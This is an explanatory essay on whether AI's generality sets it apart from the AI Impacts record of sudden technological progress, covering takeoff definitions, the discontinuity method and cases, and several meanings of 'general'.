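# Does AI's generality set it apart from the technologies in the record of sudden progress?

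## What is the record of sudden technological progress, and why might AI not belong in it?

The record of sudden technological progress is a collection of historical cases in which a single advance carried some measure far beyond its earlier trend. In 1919, for example, the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic nonstop averaged about four times the speed of the fastest regular liner. Liners had been getting faster in small steps for some eighty years. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) have examined such cases because they disagree about whether AI will improve steadily or in leaps. Most of the cases concern narrow metrics, which measure one property of one kind of thing, such as the speed of a crossing, the height of a structure or the power of an explosive. AI developers want systems that do many things at once, and it is not obvious that the older cases are a guide to how such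 systems will progress.

Much of the disagreement is about "takeoff", the passage from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects the competing definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff in clock time, with a fast one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. Even that would be extremely fast by historical standards, so "slow" here means something closer to "without a sudden jump".

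The answer affects how developers plan for safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The strategy assumes that general capability, meaning AI systems' overall performance across many kinds of task, will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, research effort and data. If so, developers can test safeguards on existing systems and extend them step by step. If capability suddenly leapt far ahead, safeguards that worked on weaker systems might fail on the new one, and developers would have had no chance to discover this beforehand.

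### Counting how many years early an advance came

The main attempt to find out how common such leaps are is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo were its primary authors, and they last updated it substantially in April 2020.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group gathered around ninety suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. For each case they took up, the researchers looked for a measure with usable data. They often had several to choose from, since one invention can affect many measures. A better cotton gin (a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton), for example, might change the pounds of cotton a worker gins in a day, the cost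 of ginning, or the number of injuries. The researchers skipped measures that nobody cares about and measures that could be contrived to contain a leap, such as seltzer deliveries to one particular street.

Then they extrapolated. At each point in a series they asked what the trend so far would have led an observer to expect. They treated most trends as linear (the same amount added every year) or exponential (the same percentage added every year), and chose between the two by judgement. For a linear trend the calculation is:

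years early = (new value − previous value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the previous value

In an invented example, the best pump in the world moves 100 litres a minute in 1900 and 140 in 1920, and a new design reaches 250 in 1925. At the earlier rate of 2 litres a minute per year, the gain of 110 would have taken 55 years. It took five, so the pump is 50 years early. If the researchers had instead judged the trend exponential, with growth of about 1.7% a year, the same gain would have taken about 34 years, and the pump would be only about 29 years early.

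The choice of curve can make an enormous difference. The steamship *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if they had been following a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical limit. AI Impacts did not generally search for such better-fitting curves. Because of the subtraction at the end of the formula, if a measure stands still for a century and then makes up exactly the lost ground in a single step, that step scores zero.

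A jump is a one-off rise of any size above trend. A discontinuity is a jump that puts a measure at least ten years ahead of its past trend, and a large discontinuity puts it at least a hundred years ahead. The researchers also judged whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible reading of the past trend. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new point decades ahead of the best-guess trend is not very surprising, so they did not want to make much of it.

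A discontinuity differs from an acceleration, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress, but the two often came together. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

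### What the search turned up

Ten events caused large robust discontinuities. They came between a little over a hundred and several thousand years early.

| Year | Event | What it moved |
|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
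| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic |
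| 1987 | The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts |

Of the trends that the group investigated, 32% contained at least one large robust discontinuity. Averaged across trends, they occurred at a rate of about 0.1% a year, which would give a typical measure roughly a 1% chance of one in a given decade. (Pooling all the years of all the trends gives a rate nearer 0.02%, but thousands of ancient years with poor data lower that figure.) Large robust discontinuities still accounted for about 14% of the total progress in an average trend, and 38% in the trends that had any.

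The 0.1% is a yearly rate, so it suits the question of whether AI will leap ahead next year. The 14% is probably the better figure for whether a particular stretch of AI progress will arrive all at once, because AI has to cross that stretch to get beyond it, however many years that takes. In a field that moves as fast as AI, a great deal of progress fits into few years, so the yearly rate alone makes a leap seem less likely than the history warrants.

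The project's totals are not all consistent. Grace reports 37 trends at the start and 38 at the end. The main page has 38, and the 32% is 12 out of 38. Most of the other differences arise because some totals count events and others count discontinuities. The researchers found 88 discontinuities of all sizes but only 63 events behind them, since one event can cause discontinuities in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, appears in three measures of structure height. Because of overlaps like this, ten events produced 14 large robust discontinuities. Grace prefers to count events when giving an absolute number, because anybody can define as many near-identical trends as they like. Of the 53 events outside the table, five caused robust discontinuities of less than a hundred years and the other 48 caused none that were robust.

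Some of the remaining differences arise because the sources were written at different times. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions only "around five" verified cases because the group wrote it before completing the search. The later material also has small inconsistencies. AI Impacts' *cases of discontinuous technological progress* dates the first intercontinental missile to 1958, while Grace puts its first successful test in August 1957. Grace expects many minor errors in the data, and would not be surprised if one or two entries on the list of ten changed, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

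### How far to trust the rates

A more serious problem is that the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain leaps. AI Impacts describes the sample as probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. The 32% therefore cannot be the chance that an arbitrary technology jumps. Both it and the yearly rate are at best loose upper bounds.

The record may leave out some sudden progress. AI Impacts studied certain trends over short periods only, and may have missed discontinuities outside them. It also excluded every case in which a measure rose from zero. The first roller coaster, for example, was infinitely many years ahead of the previous trend. Counting such firsts would make discontinuities universal and uninteresting, so the exclusion seems sensible, but it might hide something relevant to AI, which could bring abilities that no earlier machine had to any degree. AI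 Impacts answers that if such a new ability were important, some broader and older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would also jump. That is plausible, but the jump would appear in the record only if somebody were tracking the broader measure.

Some academic literature also doubts that technological discontinuities exist at all. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) reviews studies in which performance improves exponentially over the long run, and concludes that no known result demonstrates a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance. On this view, a technology that improves quickly will appear to leap when many data points are missing. This objection predates the list of ten, and the requirement of robustness partly answers it, though that requirement relies on a researcher's judgement rather than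 a statistical test. The objection has some force against old and patchy series, but very little against nuclear weapons. They were thousands of times as powerful by weight as any earlier explosive, and missing data could not plausibly account for so large a gap.

### Three claims about generality

Google DeepMind uses this history as a base rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites the AI Impacts findings as evidence that large leaps are rare wherever people put heavy effort into improving something, and infers that they will be rare in AI. However, AI Impacts measured progress over calendar time, whereas DeepMind's assumption is about progress relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, and explicitly allows for rapid acceleration in calendar time. Some of the historical leaps, including the atomic bomb, followed a huge rise in spending, so they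 might look smaller relative to inputs. That would strengthen DeepMind's case, but AI Impacts did not measure it.

The inference also holds only if AI is the same sort of thing as the technologies in the sample, and it may not be. Of the 38 trends, 24 measured what AI Impacts calls a feature, a good quality that is far from covering the whole purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. Only two trends came from AI, the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in an image-labeling contest. Neither contained a discontinuity, and both are also narrow metrics.

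AI Impacts has considered a number of arguments that AGI differs from other technologies and finds them uncompelling, "but not decisively so". At the time, it described the base rate of discontinuities for all technologies as extremely low. After the wider search, Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than Grace had previously thought, though still not that common. This raises the base rate a little but leaves the arguments unchanged. The arguments about generality rest on three claims, which do not all support the same conclusion.

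One argument is that generality makes a jump more likely. If a single method underlies most intellectual skills, improving it improves all of those skills together, whereas a new theory of bridge design only makes longer bridges possible. AI Impacts calls a version of this argument "one algorithm": if intelligence is conceptually simple, people might discover it in very few steps, perhaps one, and each step would be worth a great deal. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a looser version. It suggests that any of a dozen factors could be the "missing piece" that puts one laboratory's AI far ahead of the rest, much as humans got far ahead of other animals. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, yet discontinuities are rare. Anyone who thinks intelligence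 is simple in a way those inventions were not needs to give a reason.

The opposite claim is that generality makes a jump less likely, because progress across many skills averages out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that a large research effort divides into many subproblems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, overall progress is the sum of partly independent contributions, which varies less than each contribution does. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise judged that sudden improvements in AI algorithms that are both large and broad are rare, but added that the evidence is very limited and that nobody can rule them out.

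Both claims start from the fact that AI covers many skills. They differ on whether those skills improve together, because they share a cause, or separately.

The remaining claim is that general technologies spread slowly, however fast their peak performance improves. Electricity is the standard example. This claim is about use and economic effect, so it could hold even if an AI system leapt far ahead of trend in the laboratory. AI Impacts makes a related point about ordinary software. When a better audio player comes out, everyone already has a slightly worse one, and they switch gradually. Several of the economists covered in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expect modest effects for a long time. William Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that growth of 20% a year was a century or more away. The paper also covers a model by Tom Davidson (2023), in which AI goes from being able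 to automate 20% of human cognitive labour to nearly all of it in about three years, on a median estimate. That estimate concerns what AI could automate, and firms may take much longer to adopt it.

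## What does "general" mean when AI is called unprecedented?

People who call AI unprecedented often mean that it is unusually general, and their opponents reply that electricity was general too. Both claims can be true, because "general" has several meanings. *AI is (not) the new* (2026), a workshop paper on AI and culture, criticises comparisons of AI to the printing press, electricity or steam power because they convey that the change is big without specifying which property of the older technology AI is supposed to share.

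The ambiguity is as old as the term "artificial general intelligence", which two people coined separately. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that could serve in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which described systems that can, among other things, learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. Gubrud's meaning is about replacing people, while Goertzel's is largely about learning. These abilities can differ, since a bright child can learn almost anything but can't do most jobs.

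At least five properties go by the name of generality:

| Sense | Closest precedent | How far AI has it in 2026 | What it implies about jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breadth:** one system does many tasks | The computer | To a large degree, but unevenly | Little by itself. It depends on whether the skills improve together |
| **Learning:** a system picks up tasks that nobody built it for | The human brain | Partly | A better way of learning could raise many skills at once |
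| **Wide use:** people use a technology across the economy | Electricity | Many people use it, fewer use it daily | Gradual economic change. It implies nothing about peak capability |
| **Replacement:** a system can stand in for a human worker in any role | Hired labour | Not yet, though it does parts of many jobs | Steady progress might have sudden effects once no task still needs a person |
| **Invention:** a technology helps to invent things, perhaps including better versions of itself | The microscope and the printing press | It is already a research tool, but people still direct AI research | Acceleration, which could resemble a jump if the feedback is strong enough |

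### Breadth comes in degrees

A computer can run a payroll and play chess, so a machine that can do many different tasks is not new. But somebody has to write a program for each task, whereas a single AI model can draft a contract, solve an equation and describe a photograph.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to put a number on this in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. To make this testable they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from over a century of test results, and adapted tests of ten broad abilities. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system with all hundred counts as AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models:

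| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Of the 30 points gained, 17 came from abilities at which GPT-4 had scored zero. AI Impacts' record leaves out rises from zero, so it would exclude these gains if each ability were measured separately, but in the combined score they count like any other progress. Two scores two years apart are not enough to show whether the rise was a jump, and they no longer describe the best systems well. As of August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores listed no newer model.

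The total also depends on how the scores for each ability are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally, because a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for speed, even though it can retain nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reporting the full profile of scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the total under a range of assumptions about how much strong abilities can make up for weak ones.

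How the ten scores are combined strongly affects whether progress looks sudden. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. If it replaced the simple total, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%, and the two years between them would show no progress. If GPT-5 then gained a single point for memory storage, its score would jump from 0% to about 49%, compared with a rise from 57% to 58% on the original scale.

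In a more recent version from Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, some of which (such as attention and awareness of one's own thinking) are missing from the earlier list of ten. They propose testing a system on private tasks, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and recording what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and the researchers think existing tests are not good enough to profile real ones.

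*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates profiles for real systems on eight dimensions. Two models from Google's Gemini 3 family scored highest overall. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects were among the weakest. The abilities ranked in a similar order across systems, so the better systems had not simply fixed a particular weakness.

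These schemes also compare AI with different people. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes an earlier Google DeepMind scale that compares AI with skilled people, calling a system "competent" when it beats half of them and "expert" when it beats 90%. The scale's 2025 update rated AI "emerging", the level below competent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that the systems of 2025 fail the ability-profile test because it requires parity on every ability. The date on which AI "becomes general" therefore depends on the definition, and a small, predictable improvement can be enough for a system to meet any of them.

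### Learning tasks that nobody built the system for

Breadth could in principle come from a very long list of separately programmed skills. Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would exclude this. *Universal Intelligence* defines it informally as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess.

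The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

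Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all other environments. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still play very well, but engineers would have to reprogram Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that records what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would rank above Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

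Nobody can plot Υ over time to look for a jump, because no procedure can calculate K in general. Legg and Veness (2011) later worked on a testable version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. The choice of weights determines what would count as a leap. An AI that suddenly became superb at discovering drugs but nothing else would barely move Υ, for the same reason that Deep Blue didn't move it.

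The human brain is the closest precedent for this kind of generality, though Legg and Hutter are unsure that people would score well, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The brain is also not a technology that engineers have improved over time, so it gives no trend to extrapolate. The two narrow AI trends in the historical record do not help either. One possible case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AI Impacts had heard it described as a discontinuity in the ability of one system to play a variety of games. The group did not investigate, and wondered whether anybody had previously put effort into that measure.

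A system can do many kinds of task well but be much worse at learning new ones. ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. According to the blogger ddxgz, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, against 100% for people, although both models had just improved on many other tests. Developers have since replaced both models, so these scores don't show what AI can do now, but they do show that high scores on familiar kinds of task don't necessarily carry over to unfamiliar ones. Whether a better learning method would improve all of a system's abilities together depends on whether intelligence has a single core.

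### Wide use is not the same as replacing workers

Economists usually use "general" in a different sense, to mean that a technology is general-purpose. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) give the three usual marks of such a technology: many sectors use it, it prompts further inventions in those sectors, and it keeps improving rapidly. The electric motor qualifies because it changed manufacturing, farming, retail and house-building.

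A technology can spread through an economy without any single device being versatile. Electricity reached factories through motors and homes through lamps, and AI could similarly spread through thousands of specialised products. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent, and say their own score measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

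AI is partway to this sort of generality. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, cite a US Census Bureau survey in which about 17% of firms used AI as of March 2026. A survey by the consultancy McKinsey put the figure at 88% in November 2025, but it relied heavily on large corporations. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, and 13% used it daily. Requests to Anthropic's Claude came disproportionately from a few groups, such as programmers and scientists. Occupations that employ 87.6% of US workers sent roughly their proportional share of requests or less.

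Replacement is a far more demanding standard. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Replacement AI" as AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. Even a perfect score on their ten abilities would not show that an AI meets this definition, because the score leaves out physical skill and specialised know-how. Todd points out that employers fill most jobs with specialists rather than randomly selected people.

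Hired labour is a precedent of a sort. Employers have always been able to hire people who could do almost any job with some training. But they could not produce more workers at will, because a new adult takes around two decades to raise, while a program can be copied with very little effort. The ability to replace workers might therefore matter for sudden jumps in progress in a way that wide use does not. If a system could fill any role, including the roles of the people who install new technology and reorganise firms around it, some of the usual causes of delay might disappear.

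### Technologies that help to invent

Cockburn and colleagues take the phrase "invention of a method of inventing" from the economist Zvi Griliches, who studied hybrid corn in the 1950s. Hybrid corn came from a technique for crossing plant lines. The technique let breeders produce many varieties, each suited to a different locality, rather than just one better variety. Lenses are another example. They were useful directly as spectacles, and in microscopes and telescopes they also opened up new fields of research.

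A method of inventing can be useful in only a few fields. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, had a profound effect on biomedicine but has no obvious relevance to energy or aerospace. Digital computing is the main precedent for a technology that both spread across the economy and changed how people invent. Cockburn and colleagues expected the same of deep learning, the family of methods behind current AI. They also wrote that the dynamics of such technologies were "as yet poorly understood", which is a reason for caution about what the precedent implies.

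In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. A technology like the light bulb raises productivity growth only while it spreads. Once everyone has it, output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than before. The dynamo stands for general-purpose technologies and the microscope for methods of inventing, both of which have longer-lasting effects on growth. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both.

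Their 2026 follow-up gives some evidence. The US patent office's index of AI-related patents began climbing in 2018, and from 2019 stayed about 50% above its earlier level. From 2023, around 60 public companies a quarter held investor calls that mentioned AI in connection with research. The calls are weak evidence, since a company can talk about AI without inventing anything with it. Baily and colleagues also suggest that AI might catalyse invention as the printing press did, by making research easier to write up, but only if the time saved in drafting exceeds the time researchers spend checking the drafts.

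None of these precedents can carry out the research that improves it. A better microscope may help a scientist design an even better one, but the scientist is still essential. Hendrycks and colleagues use the name "Recursive AI" for a system that could do all AI research and development without human input and so produce markedly better AI. Some programmers who build AI already delegate substantial work to AI agents, so this feedback already partly exists. Such feedback would accelerate progress. AI Impacts observes that each step would come only a little faster than the last, but if the growth rate rose quickly enough, people might experience it much as they would a discontinuity.

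### Changing the meaning halfway through

Arguments about AI and history often go wrong by establishing one kind of generality and then drawing a conclusion that requires another. Typically, the premise is that AI will affect everything, as electricity did, but the conclusion holds only if AI can replace workers or improve itself.

One argument for a jump, which AI Impacts calls "starting high", assumes that fully developed AGI would be far beyond current capabilities on a variety of measures. It infers that "the minimal functional AGI is also unusually impactful", so important measures might leap when the first such system appears. But the first electric motors did not have an enormous impact, even though mature electrical technology did on a variety of measures. AI Impacts knows of no general tendency for technologies that end up very important to cause larger discontinuities at the start.

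The inference would work if the first functional AGI could already fill any job or take over AI research, which is what some people mean by AGI. They then need a separate argument that the systems just before it would be much less useful, because otherwise the first AGI would be only a little better than its predecessors. AI Impacts is paraphrasing a view it rejects, and says it doesn't understand one of the supporting reasons well enough to relay it, so a proponent might have a better version of the argument.

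AI Impacts makes a similar mistake in the other direction when it answers the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI ever faster. It replies that the world is full of positive feedback loops, and that hardly any of them grow so quickly, or for so long, that they outweigh everything else. That is true of the feedback around general-purpose technologies. Better microprocessors led firms to invent new uses for them, and demand from those uses encouraged still better microprocessors. But people did the inventing at every stage, and there were only so many of them. The intelligence explosion argument is about a cycle in which AI does the inventing. Its premise, in AI Impacts' own summary, is that the main source of intelligence has so far been human brains, which nobody has substantially improved.

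The reply is still a reasonable starting point, because most feedback loops die out and anyone who expects this one to be different should say why. AI research might also slow down because computing power runs short or the remaining problems get harder. But we can't determine how fast this feedback loop would run by counting ordinary ones. AI Impacts says it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the feedback predicted very fast growth. Such models would have to estimate how much research AI can do without people, and the history of microprocessors contains no measurement of that.

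## Which historical measures jumped, and were they the narrow ones?

If leaps happen mainly in narrow metrics, the historical record is a poor guide to systems that do many things at once. All ten events that caused large robust discontinuities did so in what AI Impacts calls features, such as the size of a ship, and none did so in a measure of how well something performed its main job. This is weaker evidence that leaps favor narrow metrics than it first appears, because a feature is not the same thing as a narrow metric, and some very narrow measures, such as the ratings of chess programs, were among the smoothest in the sample.

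### Features jumped more than measures of performance

AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends in two ways. The first separated technical measures, which concern basic physical quantities, from measures of products, whole industries and society. The second separated features, "performance proxies" and "value proxies". Performance proxies approximate the purpose of the work, such as the amount of cotton a worker gins in a day. Value proxies approximate the work's overall worth after costs, such as the real price of books.

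| Type of trend | Number of trends | Share with any discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 81% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 33% | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 13% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The 22 trends that were not product features averaged 0.7 discontinuities each, and 0.3 large ones. The difference is mostly in how many discontinuities a trend had. Grace notes that product trends were less than twice as likely as technical ones to have any. The last row of the table depends entirely on one trend, the number of books produced per century. That trend has a data point only every fifty or hundred years, so a point that is a century off the best guess is not very surprising.

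The sample is also smaller than it looks. Four of the trends measure the height of structures, four the size of ships, and three the speed of crossing the Atlantic. These eleven trends contain about 60 of the 73 discontinuities in product features, and they overlap. For example, the passenger and military records for crossing the Atlantic are the same until 1957.

The researchers did not choose curves consistently. They counted well over a dozen discontinuities in the size of Royal Navy ships by assuming linear or exponential growth, although a hyperbola would remove all of them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) calculates that optical fibre came 27 years early on an ordinary exponential trend, but for telecommunications the researchers preferred a steeper curve, on which the logarithm of performance itself grows exponentially, and counted no discontinuity.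 That may well be the right curve, but treating the Navy's ships the same way would cut the average for product features from 4.6 to around 3.5, which is still far above the other types.

Selection could explain some of the rest. Grace points out that the outsiders who suggested cases may be better at spotting leaps in some kinds of trend than in others. Features are also easier to measure than value. A ship's length, for example, is much easier to find than the value of its voyages. None of the sample's only three value proxies contained a discontinuity, but the data were so poor that the researchers could easily have missed one. Features probably do jump more, but the exact ratio means little.

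This comparison suggests that leaps are more common in measures that are remote from what people want. It does not test breadth. Cotton ginned per worker per day is about as narrow as a metric can be, yet it belongs to one of the smoother groups, and nearly all 38 trends are narrow in the same sense. A score that combines many AI skills could be very broad and still be remote from what people want AI to do.

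### The same invention on different measures

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this around 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend, and over 3,000 years ahead on other readings of the earlier data. The researchers think the jump was sudden mainly because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones, though people often credit the chain reaction.

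Nuclear weapons brought no obvious leap in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. TNT had cost roughly $10,400 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, about $5,600 for the same energy. Spreading the cost of the development programme over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton.

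These numbers are very rough. The price of a nuclear bomb comes from an anecdote about an airman who told an admiral that the weapon had cost about $25 million. The conventional prices cover only the explosive material, which makes conventional bombs look cheaper than they were. There is also no long series of prices to extrapolate, so the researchers could not calculate a discontinuity. Still, a jump in cost-effectiveness anywhere near as large as the jump in power would be hard to miss.

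The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was an enormous advance, but only for short messages. It took about 16 hours to send 98 words. The fastest ships took over a week, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a message of 140 characters, a length the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. On that measure, the first cable came 2,085 years early and the second, in 1866, another 1,335 years early. If they had used a long newspaper article, the first cable would have shown no jump.

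A more general measure of telecommunications is bandwidth multiplied by distance. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in this measure between 1840 and 2015. (A January 2023 note warns that the page contains uncorrected errors, which probably don't affect that conclusion.) However, the series covers only telecommunications, not mail ships, so it could not have shown the leap of 1858, which came from the switch from ships to cables.

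The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun jumped ahead for a less impressive reason: their makers gave up a great deal for one feature. The *Great Eastern*, designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. Brunel intended it to carry passengers to the Far East, but Grace reports that the demand never existed. The ship apparently never sailed with full holds, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it. It then laid cables, including the successful one of 1866.

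Germany used the Paris Gun in 1918 to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 42 kilometres, an altitude AI Impacts scores as 227 years early. (Grace gives the previous record as around one mile, but that must be a slip, because the project's own table has a balloon at 7,280 metres in 1804.) The gun fired a small payload, needed new barrels frequently and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. It was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. If so, the altitude record depended more on demand for altitude than on the state of technology, and its jump is weak evidence about how technology progresses.

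Some leaps in features were much more useful. The George Washington Bridge relied on a new theory that the deck of a long suspension bridge could be far thinner than engineers had assumed. Its deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, when 60 times was normal. As of 2016, the bridge was the busiest motor bridge in the world.

### How steady progress turns into a leap

Four of the ten largest events happened in records for crossing the Atlantic. This is probably not a coincidence. Such a record includes only things that can cross the Atlantic, so it can miss years of progress in a technology that cannot yet get across. The first non-stop flight is the clearest case:

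1. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships, too little to count as a discontinuity.
2. Over the next sixteen years planes became faster and flew further. None of this affected the Atlantic record, because no plane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so in one go.
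3. In 1919 a modified bomber finally had the range. It crossed at 106 knots, and all the speed that planes had gained since 1903 entered the record at once.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts this crossing 351 years ahead of the previous trend. The record jumped in 1919 because planes had previously been unable to cross the Atlantic, not because they had suddenly become faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one discontinuity between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956.

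This can happen only if a new technology has to meet a requirement that the record doesn't measure, in this case range, before it can enter the record. It must also be improving faster than the existing technology, so that it is well ahead by the time it qualifies. If planes had gained range earlier and speed later, they would have entered the record at about the speed of a ship and then gradually become faster.

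With the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, the requirement practically guaranteed a leap. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, then:

maximum range = (launch speed)² ÷ g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. To travel 1,600 miles, a missile needs a launch speed of about 5,000 metres per second. At the best launch angle, 45 degrees, its horizontal speed would be about 7,000 knots. A Lockheed Constellation aeroplane had set the existing record of 288 knots in 1945, so even the slowest missile that could cross the Atlantic would have been about 24 times as fast as the record.

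AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the Soviet R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots, a speed reached around 500 years earlier than the previous trend implied. The researchers are unsure of the missile's speed, but this hardly affects the conclusion that it came at least a hundred years early. Otherwise, it would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometres of its launch site.

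A leap of this kind can be predictable. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets improve faster than planes could have forecast that the Atlantic record would leap once rockets were fast enough to cross an ocean. The leap was not inevitable, since planes might have improved just as quickly, but there was reason to expect it in the trend for rockets and none in the Atlantic record alone. For AI, this is a reason to track abilities that are improving steadily but do not yet affect the measures most people follow.

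### A broader record is not always a smoother one

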